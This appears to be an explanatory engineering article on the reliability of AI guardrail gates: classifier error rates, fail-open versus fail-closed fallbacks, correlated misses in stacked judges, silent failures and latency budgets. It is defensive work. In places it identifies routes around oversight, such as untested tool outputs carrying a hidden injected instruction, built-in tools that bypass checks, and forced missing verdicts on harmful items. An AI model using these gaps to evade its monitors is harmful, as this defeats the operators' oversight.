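# Reliability of governance layers in AI pipelines: latency budgets, stateless design and failure of gates

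## What a governance layer does and how it can fail

A governance layer is a set of automatic checks between an AI model and its users or tools. Companies that build assistants on large language models add these checks because a model can produce text that breaks the law or the company's own rules. Many assistants also search files, send e-mail, change records and run code. Each check, or gate, can allow, block or change what passes through it, and its decision is called a verdict. Software vendors mostly sell gates as "guardrails".

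In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) use "governance" to mean a layer that allows, blocks, defers or escalates what a running system proposes to do, and the process by which people correct that layer. Most writing on AI uses the word for laws, principles and the duties of organisations. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds rollback, human approval and audit logs to the layer's functions. Even the automatic checks alone raise questions of reliability: how often a gate decides wrongly, how long it takes, and what happens to a request when the gate does not respond.

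Keeping the checks outside the model lets an operator change a safety rule without redeploying the application. This advantage is central to Bhavsar's advice in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk. However, it also puts one more piece of software between the user and the answer, and that software can crash, stall or be bypassed.

### One request through four gates

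The accounts office of a small company might use an assistant made up of a language model and a few tools, including a file search and an e-mail program. An employee asks it to find the March invoice from the paper supplier and send it to the company's accountant.

A fixed rule check first compares the characters of the message with written patterns, such as the format of a credit card number. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines, failover routing* (2026) describes a commercial gate that blocks a message or masks the part that matches a pattern. Customers write the patterns, which can cover social security numbers, card formats or the secret keys that programs use to log in. The same message always gets the same result. The employee's request contains no forbidden pattern, so the rule check allows it.

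An input classifier stands between the rule check and the model and sorts text into categories by its meaning. Today the classifier is often a language model itself. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes one built to look for confidential data in programmers' prompts. It receives a policy in plain English as its instructions and returns a decision to allow, block or review the prompt, along with the categories that apply. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets the operator choose how severe a text must be before the classifier flags it, according to its documentation. A lower threshold stops more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

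The model now receives the message and proposes two tool calls, which are structured instructions for other software to carry out. One searches the files, and the other sends an e-mail with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The policy check examines each proposal before it reaches the tool. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines a format for the input to such checks, which includes the tool's name, the call's arguments, the identity and role of the person the assistant acts for, the state of the conversation and the results of earlier classifiers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends, for security work, comparing the target, action, arguments and caller's identity with an approved scope. In the accounts office, the check must decide whether this employee's assistant may send invoices to this address.

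OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, lists three possible results of a policy check: let the call go ahead, skip it and send back a refusal message, or halt the whole run with an error. A text classifier is a poor substitute for a policy check. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer's disk. A text classifier's verdict on the command will vary with the surrounding text, even though the deletion is irreversible in every case.

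After the e-mail is sent, the model writes a short confirmation, and the output classifier checks it before the employee sees it. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), this gate is the last point of enforcement and can block a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the model. That design uses the same classification model for input and output, which simplifies maintenance but makes both gates depend on one component. In the accounts office, the output classifier allows the confirmation, and the request is complete.

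All four gates in this example are stateless. Each applies its fixed rules to the current request and keeps no information between requests, though the surrounding software may include some history in the request.

### Waiting for a verdict

A synchronous check holds an item back until the verdict arrives, so with a synchronous output classifier the employee sees none of the reply until the classifier has finished. An asynchronous check runs while the item is on its way or afterwards, so the employee may have read the first lines of a reply when the classifier blocks the rest. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that, for replies that appear piece by piece, synchronous mode adds delay and asynchronous mode may expose the user to inappropriate text. Input checks can also run either way. OpenAI's toolkit by default starts the input check and the model at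 the same time, which reduces delay, but the model may have run a tool before the check blocks the request. If a check finishes after an action such as sending an e-mail, it can record the harm but can no longer prevent it.

Operators who use synchronous checks therefore need a latency budget, which is a limit on how much time the checks can add to a response. With a budget of 300 milliseconds, four gates that run one after another fit if each takes 60 milliseconds (240 in total), but not if each takes 90 (360 in total).

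Average latency is a bad guide to whether a budget holds. If 980 of 1,000 checks take 50 milliseconds and the other 20 take two seconds, the average is only 89 milliseconds. Engineers therefore prefer percentiles. The 99th percentile, written p99, is the time within which 99% of checks finish, which is two seconds in this example. The delay in these slow cases is called tail latency.

The caller (the software that asked for the verdict) has a timeout, after which it stops waiting. Park and colleagues set theirs to 10 seconds by default, so a verdict that takes 11 seconds has no effect, even if it is correct.

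When the caller times out waiting for a gate, the pipeline must still either pass or block the item. Suppose the output classifier crashes before it checks the employee's confirmation. A gate that fails open lets the confirmation through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it, so the employee sees an error message instead of a harmless sentence. The Coder Cafe, an engineering newsletter, describes failing open as favoring availability over control, and failing closed as the reverse. Which is better depends on how much harm an unchecked item and an interruption would each cause.

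A governance layer fails stale when it keeps using the last valid rules or model because new ones cannot load. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for others, has adopted this approach for its classifier that detects automated visitors. If the system cannot read a new configuration, it rejects the update and keeps using the old one. It fails open only if the old one is also missing. The classifier continues to issue verdicts in the meantime, but any patterns the operator added in the new configuration do not take effect until it loads.

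A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a service that keeps failing. After ten failed calls in a row, for example, it stops all calls to the classifier for thirty seconds and immediately applies a preset fallback, open or closed. Users then don't have to wait for the full timeout on every request, and the classifier has time to recover.

### Four ways to be unreliable

A gate can return a wrong verdict. A miss occurs when it examines a harmful item and allows it, and a false block occurs when it stops a harmless one. In the accounts office, a miss would be allowing a reply that discloses a colleague's salary to the employee. A false block would be stopping the invoice because the gate mistook the phrase "final demand" for a threat.

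A gate can also return no verdict. Park and colleagues list four ways this can happen in their own design: the classifier does not answer within the timeout, its reply does not follow the required format, the connection to it fails, or it returns a decision value that the program does not recognise. A gate's no-verdict rate is the share of requests for which it returns no usable decision in time. Missing verdicts need different defences from wrong ones, a distinction made explicit in *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks tool calls inside the operating system. When the model behind its check is unavailable, the gate denies every tool call until the model recovers. This rule does not protect against a model that is running and returns a well-formed, confident and false answer, because nothing in the answer indicates a fault.

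A verdict can also arrive late. Engineers distinguished late replies from missing ones long before language models. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) defines an omission failure as the absence of an agreed reply, a timing failure as a reply outside the agreed interval, and a crash as continuous omission until someone restarts the system. A timeout turns some late verdicts into missing ones, but a verdict that arrives before the timeout can still be late. If a correct verdict takes nine seconds, a synchronous gate keeps the employee waiting for that time, while an asynchronous gate lets nine seconds' worth of text go out. Bhavsar likewise lists a check that overruns its latency budget separately from one that times out or breaks down.

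Finally, an item may never reach the gate. Coverage is the share of routes and content types that pass through the gate. In the accounts office, none of the four gates checks what the tools return, so an instruction to the model hidden in the supplier's invoice would reach the model unchecked. Microsoft offers a separate checkpoint for tool responses, but its classifiers scan tool calls and responses only if the operator has configured controls there, and they do not cover the prompts and outputs of audio models. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool checks run only on functions to which a developer has attached them, and OpenAI's built-in tools for running commands and applying changes to files bypass them. A gate on the traffic between user and model does not receive the tool calls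 that follow, and a gate on tool calls does not receive the conversation that led to them. Help Net Security draws attention to this gap.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) call an action "checked" if it crosses a gate, "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing one, and "prevented" if some other barrier, such as a network filter, stops it. They warn that "checked" does not mean the gate decided correctly.

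### What an accuracy score leaves out

Developers usually describe a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. The table shows what can happen to an item that reaches a gate.

| Item | Allow | Block | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Miss | Correct | Passes if the gate fails open, stops if it fails closed |
| Harmless | Correct | False block | Passes if the gate fails open, stops if it fails closed |

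Accuracy covers only the allow and block columns. It excludes the last column, as well as items that never reached the gate and so aren't in the table. A late verdict may even count as a success, because the classifier's log contains a correct answer although the caller gave up before it arrived.

The following figures are invented round numbers for use in calculations and describe no real product. Each of the four gates wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless items it examines and returns no verdict for 0.1% of the items that reach it. Each of the two classifiers misses 20% of the harmful items it examines. The fixed rule check and the policy check have no assigned miss rate, because what they miss depends on what their rules list.

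Suppose 10,000 messages reach the input classifier and 100 of them are harmful. About 10 get no verdict. Among the other 9,990, the classifier makes about 20 misses and 99 false blocks, so its accuracy is 98.8%. If a fault instead leaves 5,000 messages without a verdict, affecting harmful and harmless messages equally, accuracy on the rest is still 98.8%. Accuracy can also mislead as a measure of wrong verdicts, because a gate that allowed all 10,000 messages would score 99%. Misses, false blocks and missing verdicts therefore each need a separate rate.

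That third rate is easy to miss. If a gate fails closed and its log records each failure as an ordinary block, a crash during a harmful request looks like a successful detection. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a check that causes the opposite confusion. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers, has an optional gate that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The gate's code converts an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request into an ordinary "allow". Two later safeguards would stop the call if they received an error, but the "allow" doesn't trigger them.

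### What each kind of evidence can show

Design analysis can prove that a route bypasses every check, and calculation can prove that a given set of small error rates adds up to a large one, but neither can supply the rates.

A latency measurement records how long a particular check took on particular hardware with particular inputs. A figure from an idle test machine may not hold on a busy service, and it does not show whether the check's verdicts were right.

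Missing verdicts are hard to study by waiting for them to occur, so engineers cause errors on purpose, for instance by shutting down a classifier during a request, and observe how the rest of the system responds. This technique, called fault injection, is the most direct test of whether a gate fails open or closed, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

Product documentation establishes what a vendor intends and which settings apply by default, as of the page's date. Incident reports are a better source on how the product behaves during an outage, because they describe failures under real load. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps*, a status notice of 27 October 2026, records intermittent failures in the detection of unsafe topics. In the first three minutes of updates, the company did not state whether the affected requests passed or were stopped. Incident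 reports also give no failure rate, and they probably underrepresent gates that fail open, since those failures may go unnoticed, while a gate that fails closed draws complaints within minutes.

Much of this evidence comes from systems similar to AI gates, such as web firewalls and detectors of automated traffic. Timeouts, crashes and unreadable configuration files affect these systems in much the same way, and lessons about fallbacks carry over fairly well. Speed measurements carry over less well, because having a language model read a whole reply takes far more computation than matching a pattern.

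## How errors and missing verdicts add up across layers

A harmless request gets through the governance layer only if every gate allows it. In the accounts office, each of the four gates wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless items it examines. If the gates err independently, a harmless request has a 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, chance of passing all four, and the other 3.9% are wrongly blocked. Missing verdicts accumulate in the same way. Each gate returns no verdict for 0.1% of items, so 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.4%, of requests lack at least one verdict. If all four gates fail closed, false blocks and missing verdicts together stop 4.3% of harmless requests.

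Bhavsar gives a more extreme example, in which five gates with 90% accuracy block 41% of legitimate traffic. This figure (1 − 0.9⁵) assumes that each gate wrongly blocks 10% of harmless items, but a gate with 90% accuracy can have a different false-block rate. The guide recommends a false-block rate below 2% for the whole chain. Four gates can meet that target only if each wrongly blocks no more than about 0.5% of harmless items, half the rate in the accounts office.

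Measured error rates can be much higher. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models on a safety benchmark. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Four independent gates that each blocked 9.1% of harmless requests would together block 32% of them, although benchmark prompts are probably harder to judge than an office's daily traffic. Lowering one kind of error tends to raise the other. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models as content moderators, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

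Testing gates one at a time can understate how often a stack of them refuses harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around one model. They estimated from each safeguard's individual results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. A safeguard can change the text that later ones receive, and testing each one alone does not capture this.

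Overlap between the gates' errors would reduce false blocks but increase misses. If all four gates wrongly blocked the same 1% of requests, for example, the layer as a whole would wrongly block only 1%.

### When two classifiers miss the same item

A harmful item gets past two classifiers only if both miss it. If each misses 20% of harmful items and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same items, the second classifier catches nothing that the first let through, and the pair still misses 20%.

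The usual argument for stacking safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth, assumes that the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion.

Software engineers have long had reason to doubt such figures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who found a similar pattern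 in programs written by twelve language models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often gates on tool calls miss the same actions. The test set contained 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

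Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent gates. If a request for human review counts as a miss, two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 gates, and one judge combined with the patterns is equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since a model from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to 1.26 gates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to this kind of diversity, since it reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. It reports the same for more accurate models, so the errors of better classifiers may overlap more.

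Judges' misses overlap partly because some items are hard for every judge. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on the measure used, and could not explain the rest. Because of this overlap, improving one gate's score may not improve the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern gate's own misses by a fifth, but the gate caught no more of the actions that any three judges together had let through.

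The results are good evidence for combining different kinds of check, but weaker evidence for multiplying their miss rates. Yang detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but a formal test did not establish independence. On another team's collection of shell commands, the mixed pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The patterns missed 46 of 87 harmful actions in cloud and software-build systems, which the default patterns did not target. Even a fully independent gate with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions its partner misses. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the gates.

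For cases between independence and complete overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint miss rate of two gates with miss rates m₁ and m₂ as

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two gates that each miss 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times ρ. Yang's pairs of judges had correlations between 0.33 and 0.60, which would put the two classifiers in the accounts office at 9% to 14%. The range is only a rough guide, because Yang's judges all read the same text, whereas the office's classifiers read the message and the reply. If one model serves as both classifiers, as in *Persona Guardrail*, the overlap could be larger.

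### What failing open adds to the miss rate

Let m be a gate's miss rate and u its no-verdict rate. Of all harmful items, a share 1 − u receives a verdict, and the gate misses m of those. The remaining share u receives no verdict and passes if the gate fails open. The effective miss rate is therefore

(1 − u)m + u

Missing verdicts matter most for the most accurate gates. With u at 0.1%, they raise a classifier's miss rate only slightly if it starts at 20% (to 20.08%), but double it if it starts at 0.1% (to 0.2%). Once m is below u, improving accuracy helps little unless the gate also returns verdicts more reliably. A gate that fails closed has an effective miss rate of (1 − u)m, but more false blocks. In the accounts office, these would rise from 1% to 1.1% at each gate.

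A verdict that refers an item to a person can amount to a missing verdict if nobody acts on it. One of Yang's judges asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops those actions and 9.8% if nobody does.

Two accurate gates in a row protect against each other's missing verdicts only if they don't fail at the same time. Suppose both have a miss rate and a no-verdict rate of 0.1%, and both fail open. If all their failures are independent, about 4 of every million harmful items pass both gates. If both depend on one model server and always lose it together, about 1,000 do. Safety engineers describe the cases in between with a common-cause factor. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines it as the probability that a failure in one channel also affects all the other working channels. With a factor of 10%, both gates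 would return no verdict on about 100 requests in a million, compared with one if their failures were independent.

All these rates are averages, and they mislead when missing verdicts cluster. A no-verdict rate of 0.1% over a 30-day month could mean that one request in a thousand gets no verdict, at random times, or that the gate had a single outage of 43 minutes, perhaps under heavy load. During the outage, the no-verdict rate u is 100%, and a gate that fails open lets every harmful item through, however accurate its classifier is.

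The average rate of missing verdicts also doesn't show which items go unchecked. Among 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a rate of 0.1% leaves ten without a verdict. If all ten are harmful, the missing-verdict rate u is 10% for harmful items, and a classifier that misses 20% of the harmful items it checks has an effective miss rate of 28%. Someone who can cause missing verdicts could concentrate them on harmful items, so an average from ordinary traffic is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

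### Choosing between open and closed

When a gate returns no verdict, the operator risks one of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the item causes harm if it passes, H the cost of that harm, and B the cost of blocking a harmless item. Letting the item through costs pH on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p)B, because the block is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Failing closed is the cheaper choice when

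pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose 1% of the messages to the accounts assistant are harmful, a wrong block costs £2 of an employee's time, and a disclosed salary costs the company £500. Letting an unchecked message through costs £5 on average and blocking it costs £1.98, so the gate should fail closed. If a disclosure cost only £100, letting the message through would cost £1 on average, and the gate should fail open. The two choices cost the same when a disclosure costs £198, because blocking every message means 99 wrong blocks, at £2 each, for each harmful message stopped.

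Bhavsar's advice to fail closed on the removal of personal data and open on adjustments of tone fits this rule, since leaking personal data does far more harm than getting the tone wrong. The guide also recommends failing open, with an alert, when a check exceeds its 200-millisecond budget. The rule does not support that as a general policy, because a leak does as much harm after a timeout as after a crash. A timeout therefore calls for the same fallback as a crash unless it changes p.

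The calculation above assumed that no other gate would stop the message. Of the example's 10,000 messages, a working input classifier passes 20 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If every harmful message that gets through leads to a harmful reply, p at the output classifier is about 0.2%. The table uses the same £500 and £2 costs for an output classifier that returns no verdict.

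| Situation | p | Cost of passing the item | Cost of stopping it | Cheaper fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier works | 0.2% | £1.02 | £2.00 | Open |
| Input classifier is also down and fails open | 1% | £5.00 | £1.98 | Closed |
| Input classifier works, but harmful items are ten times as likely to lack an output verdict | 2% | £10.00 | £1.96 | Closed |

The right fallback for one classifier therefore changes when the other fails. An operator who sets the output classifier to fail open based on normal operation will have the wrong setting during an outage that affects both. The last row could arise if, for example, harmful replies were longer and timed out more often. The operator then needs p for the items without a verdict, which may be far from the average for all traffic.

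A cruder backup check can cost less than either fallback. For the case in the first row, a backup that misses half of the harmful items and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would cost about £0.53 per item.

Measured values of p vary widely. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human labellers judged 17.1% of 5,000 prompts harmful but only 2.9% of the responses. At those rates, failing closed is the better choice at an input gate once the harm is about five times as bad as a wrong block, and at an output gate once it is 33 times as bad. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 1,535 harmful cases among 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.7%). Of its 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Changing the model behind the gates may therefore change p even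 if users' prompts stay the same. Ordinary office traffic probably contains a far smaller share of harmful items than either collection.

A gate's own log is not a reliable source for p, the share of responses that are harmful. The response grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* flagged 303 responses, of which 70 were harmful, and missed another 76 harmful ones. Its flag rate of 6.1% was about twice the true share.

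An operator who knows only a range for p can still use the rule. If p is between 0.1% and 5%, failing closed is right throughout the range when H is more than 999 times B, and failing open is right throughout when H is less than 19 times B. In the accounts office, H is 250 times B, so the better choice depends on p. Failing open could cost the office up to £23 more per item than failing closed, while failing closed could cost at most £1.50 more than failing open. This difference favours failing closed until somebody has measured p. The cost of a block may also change as an outage goes on, because one blocked message wastes a few minutes but a blocked afternoon can delay the company's payments.

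### Failures that nobody notices

When a gate fails open, its operator may not notice that it has stopped working. Emergency shutdown systems at chemical plants have the same problem, since they may break unnoticed long before anyone needs them. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the probability of such a system having already failed grows until someone finds and repairs the fault.

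Suppose silent failures occur at an average rate λ, and engineers test the device at intervals of length T. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test reveals it. Multiplying the rate by the average duration gives the device's average unavailability, the share of time for which it is out of action:

λT/2

If a gate fails silently once a year and its operator tests it monthly, it is out of action 4.2% of the time (1 × 1/12 ÷ 2). Hourly tests reduce this to 0.006%. The formula assumes quick repairs and a small λT, the expected number of failures between tests. With one failure and one test a year, it gives 50%, whereas an exact calculation with a constant failure rate gives 37%.

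If the gate fails open, this unavailability is part of its no-verdict rate. With monthly tests, it would raise the effective miss rate from 0.1% to 4.3% for a very accurate gate, and from 20% to 23% for a less accurate one.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes the formula from an engineering standard, BS EN 61508-6, and limits its use to devices that face at most one demand a year. An AI gate may face thousands an hour. The share of time out of action is still λT/2, but a busy gate is likely to let harmful items through during almost any long failure, whereas a shutdown system may fail and return to service before an emergency occurs. If 100 harmful messages arrive each day, one silent failure lets about 1,500 pass unchecked under monthly testing and about two under hourly testing. A note from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares the probability of failure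 on demand with the rate of failures per hour for heavily used devices. The permitted probability falls as demands become more frequent, but the permitted hourly rate stays the same.

More frequent tests help only with failures that the tests can reveal. A test message containing a forbidden phrase would reveal a crashed classifier, but not one that has lost its rules on another topic. If the hourly test misses one failure in ten, and those failures last until a yearly review, they alone leave the gate partly disabled about 5% of the time. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, testing can also cause new defects and mistakes in returning a component to service. The failure rate λ is the hardest quantity to obtain, because unnoticed failures go unrecorded.

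### A cost model tested on card payments

Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, puts the costs of errors, blocks and delay into one ratio. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications* (IJACSA) and describes a gate between a prediction model and whoever receives the prediction. The gate gives each output a score from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of three parts:

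- whether the output has the correct form
- whether the record of the model and data behind it is complete
- whether the input resembles the training data and the model is confident.

The gate releases outputs at or above an upper threshold and blocks those at or below a lower one. It adds an explanation and a warning flag to outputs in between, a step the paper calls remediation.

The ratio η is the cost of the errors that the gate intercepts divided by the cost of running the gate. The running cost includes 1 unit for each wrong block, 0.5 for each remediation and 0.001 for each millisecond of delay. When η is above 1, the intercepted errors would have cost more than running the gate.

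Al Shehri tested the gate on a public set of 284,807 card transactions, training a fraud classifier on the earliest 80% and using the rest for evaluation. The test stream also contained 100 requests with values distorted far beyond the normal range, using a scaling factor of 8. The gate intercepted 99 of these requests, and 16 of the 38 outputs that were wrong. It caught far fewer requests when the distortion was milder, with 14 of 100 intercepted at a scaling factor of 3 and only 2 of 100 at a factor of 2.

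Whether governance was worthwhile depended on what counted as an error. If releasing any output based on a distorted request counted as a harm, even when the prediction was right, η was 4.52. If only wrong predictions counted, η was 0.51 or 0.69, depending on how the model weighted them. The classifier made few mistakes, and the gate was penalized for a wrong block whenever it stopped a distorted request that had a correct prediction.

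Most of the running cost came from delay. The gate prevented 104 errors worth 1,040 units, so an η of 4.52 implies a running cost of about 230 units. A mean delay of 3.74 milliseconds across 57,062 requests accounts for about 213 of them. In a separate test of the gate's components, Al Shehri recorded a delay of 0.028 milliseconds per request, and η for the full gate was 57.6. Removing the check for unusual inputs raised η to 480, but the gate then caught only 1% of the distorted requests. A gate that rarely intervenes can have a high η because its running cost is low, so Al Shehri advises reporting η only alongside the share of errors intercepted.

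The paper also simulates failures of the gate itself.

| Gate failure rate | Fail open: unchecked outputs | Fail open: η | Fail closed: correct outputs denied | Fail closed: η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 4.52 | 57 | 3.62 |
| 1% | 575 | 4.48 | 574 | 1.29 |
| 5% | 2,863 | 4.29 | 2,855 | 0.34 |

Failing open looks far better here, but that result depends largely on the penalties assigned. About 0.2% of the outputs were errors (p), and the penalty was 10 units for letting an error through (H) and 1 for a wrong block (B). Failing closed is better when pH > (1 − p)B. With these values, the expected penalty is about 0.02 units for letting an unchecked output through and nearly 1 for stopping it. Failing closed would be better only if H were more than about 450 units. Al Shehri also concludes that neither policy is a safe default without a stated cost model.

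The experiment demonstrates the method usefully, but it is weak evidence about gates for language models because it used only one numerical dataset and artificial faults. The paper's results are presented as coming from a held-out half, but the reported decisions cover the whole test period, so the gate may have been tuned on some of the data later used to test it. The penalty for delay transfers especially poorly to slower gates. At the same 0.001 units per millisecond, a 100-millisecond text classifier would incur a penalty of about 5,700 units on this traffic, more than five times the value of the errors the gate prevented.

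## How a latency budget is divided and what load does to it

Al Shehri's cost model weights every millisecond of delay equally. Most operators instead limit the total response time and give the checks whatever time the model and the network don't use. If the accounts office wants the first words of a reply on screen within two seconds, and the model and the network take 1.7 seconds, the checks have a latency budget of 300 milliseconds.

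Chat services track the time to first token, which is the wait before any text appears (a token is a word or part of one), and the total response time, which also includes writing the rest. A check can add a lot to the total while barely affecting the time to first token. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a gate that scores each token as the model writes it. Waiting for the first score raised the time to first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds, but scoring a 1,024-token reply raised the total from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. An output classifier that reads only finished replies mainly delays the first words. At 40 milliseconds per token, a 200-token reply takes eight seconds to write, so the employee in the accounts office would wait almost ten seconds to see any text even if the check itself took no time.

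### Where the limits come from

Some of the most explicit latency limits come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs speed tests for AI systems. Its current round requires 99% of requests to receive their first token within 1.5 to 3 seconds, depending on the model and the kind of service (MLCommons, 2026). An earlier round set a limit of 450 milliseconds for one chat model, based on industry research, user surveys and performance data from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in late 2024. For a small model, MLCommons allows two seconds in general use and half a second for tools such as code assistants. These limits partly reflect what hardware can do, so they are a loose guide to how long users will wait. A governance layer that takes 200 milliseconds uses 10% of a two-second limit but 44% of a 450-millisecond one.

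Research on users gives rougher figures. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) restates three old rules: a response feels immediate within 0.1 seconds, people keep their train of thought through a wait of about one second, and their attention drifts after about ten. Below 0.1 seconds, according to the usability site UX Tigers, people feel that they caused the result themselves. Tan and colleagues also varied the wait for a chatbot's first words in an experiment with 240 people, and those who waited two seconds rated the replies less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited nine or twenty. People were less patient with spoken virtual agents. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants favoured the agents that replied after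 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5. Neither experiment tested differences of a few hundred milliseconds, the range that matters for most checks.

Telephone assistants have less time. People usually leave no more than 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) adds up the stages before a caller hears anything: detecting the end of the caller's sentence, completing the transcript, waiting for the model's first text, turning it into sound and playing it. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, estimates 150 to 300 milliseconds for the first two stages and 100 to 200 for producing sound, and suggests about 500 for the model. The total is 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a one-second limit leaves at most 250 milliseconds for the checks, and possibly none.

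Voice agents can be much slower than that before anyone adds a gate. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played recorded callers to three agents and measured median waits of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. A tool call added about one second. Two of the agents ran on software that reports its own latency, but the reported figures were 9% and 22% below the caller's actual wait. A budget based on those figures would overstate the time available for checks. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a reply as late once it takes 2.75 seconds, or four seconds if the agent calls a tool. Under the 2.75-second limit, the agent with a median wait of 2.62 seconds could spend only about 130 milliseconds on checks before half its replies were late.

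Some machines need decisions faster than a language model can make them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot under a safety rule with a 500-millisecond window. The models' median response times in the main runs ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. The paper concludes that fixed checks on board the robot must enforce any rule that depends on fast reactions.

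Vendors often quote a budget for the checks alone. In a guide, Bhavsar gives a budget of 50 to 200 milliseconds and claims, without evidence, that users won't notice a delay of that length. Bhavsar also estimates that five stages of checks, from pattern matching to a small language model, take up to 240 milliseconds in total, so a request that goes through all five can exceed the budget.

In *Persona Guardrail*, Uber gives each call to the gate a fixed share of the application's response time. This works out at less than 100 milliseconds at p90, the time within which 90% of calls finish. If each interaction uses two calls with independent delays, the gate can meet this target even when up to 19% of interactions include a call that takes longer than 100 milliseconds.

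### Four ways to arrange the checks

When checks run in sequence, their times add up. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a vendor's description of its gateway, gives minimum times of 30 to 200 milliseconds for each of three safety models from Nvidia, and 180 to 350 milliseconds for all three in sequence. When checks run in parallel, the total time is that of the slowest check, so the same three would take about 200 milliseconds at best.

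Parallel checks all receive the original text, so a gate that masks card numbers must finish before the others start. Running checks in parallel also uses computing time on requests that a quick first check would have blocked, although Traefik's gateway cancels the remaining checks as soon as one blocks. Traefik's suggested pipeline runs pattern rules and a personal-data detector first, then runs the safety models in parallel. By the vendor's own figures, the pattern rules take less than a millisecond, the detector takes about 200 milliseconds, and the request reaches the main model after about 400 milliseconds. Checks written in ordinary code add little latency wherever they run. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured averages of 0.1 to 0.26 milliseconds for its own checks.

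An input check can also run while the model generates the reply. If the pipeline holds the reply until the check finishes, the check adds delay only if it takes longer than the model takes to produce its first token. When the first token takes 500 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond check adds nothing and an 800-millisecond check adds 300. The operator pays for text generated in reply to blocked messages, but this costs little if the check blocks 1% of messages. *Persona Guardrail* rules out this arrangement by requiring a request to pass the check before the agent executes anything. A pipeline could hold back tool calls as well as text, but the check would then delay any task that starts with a tool call.

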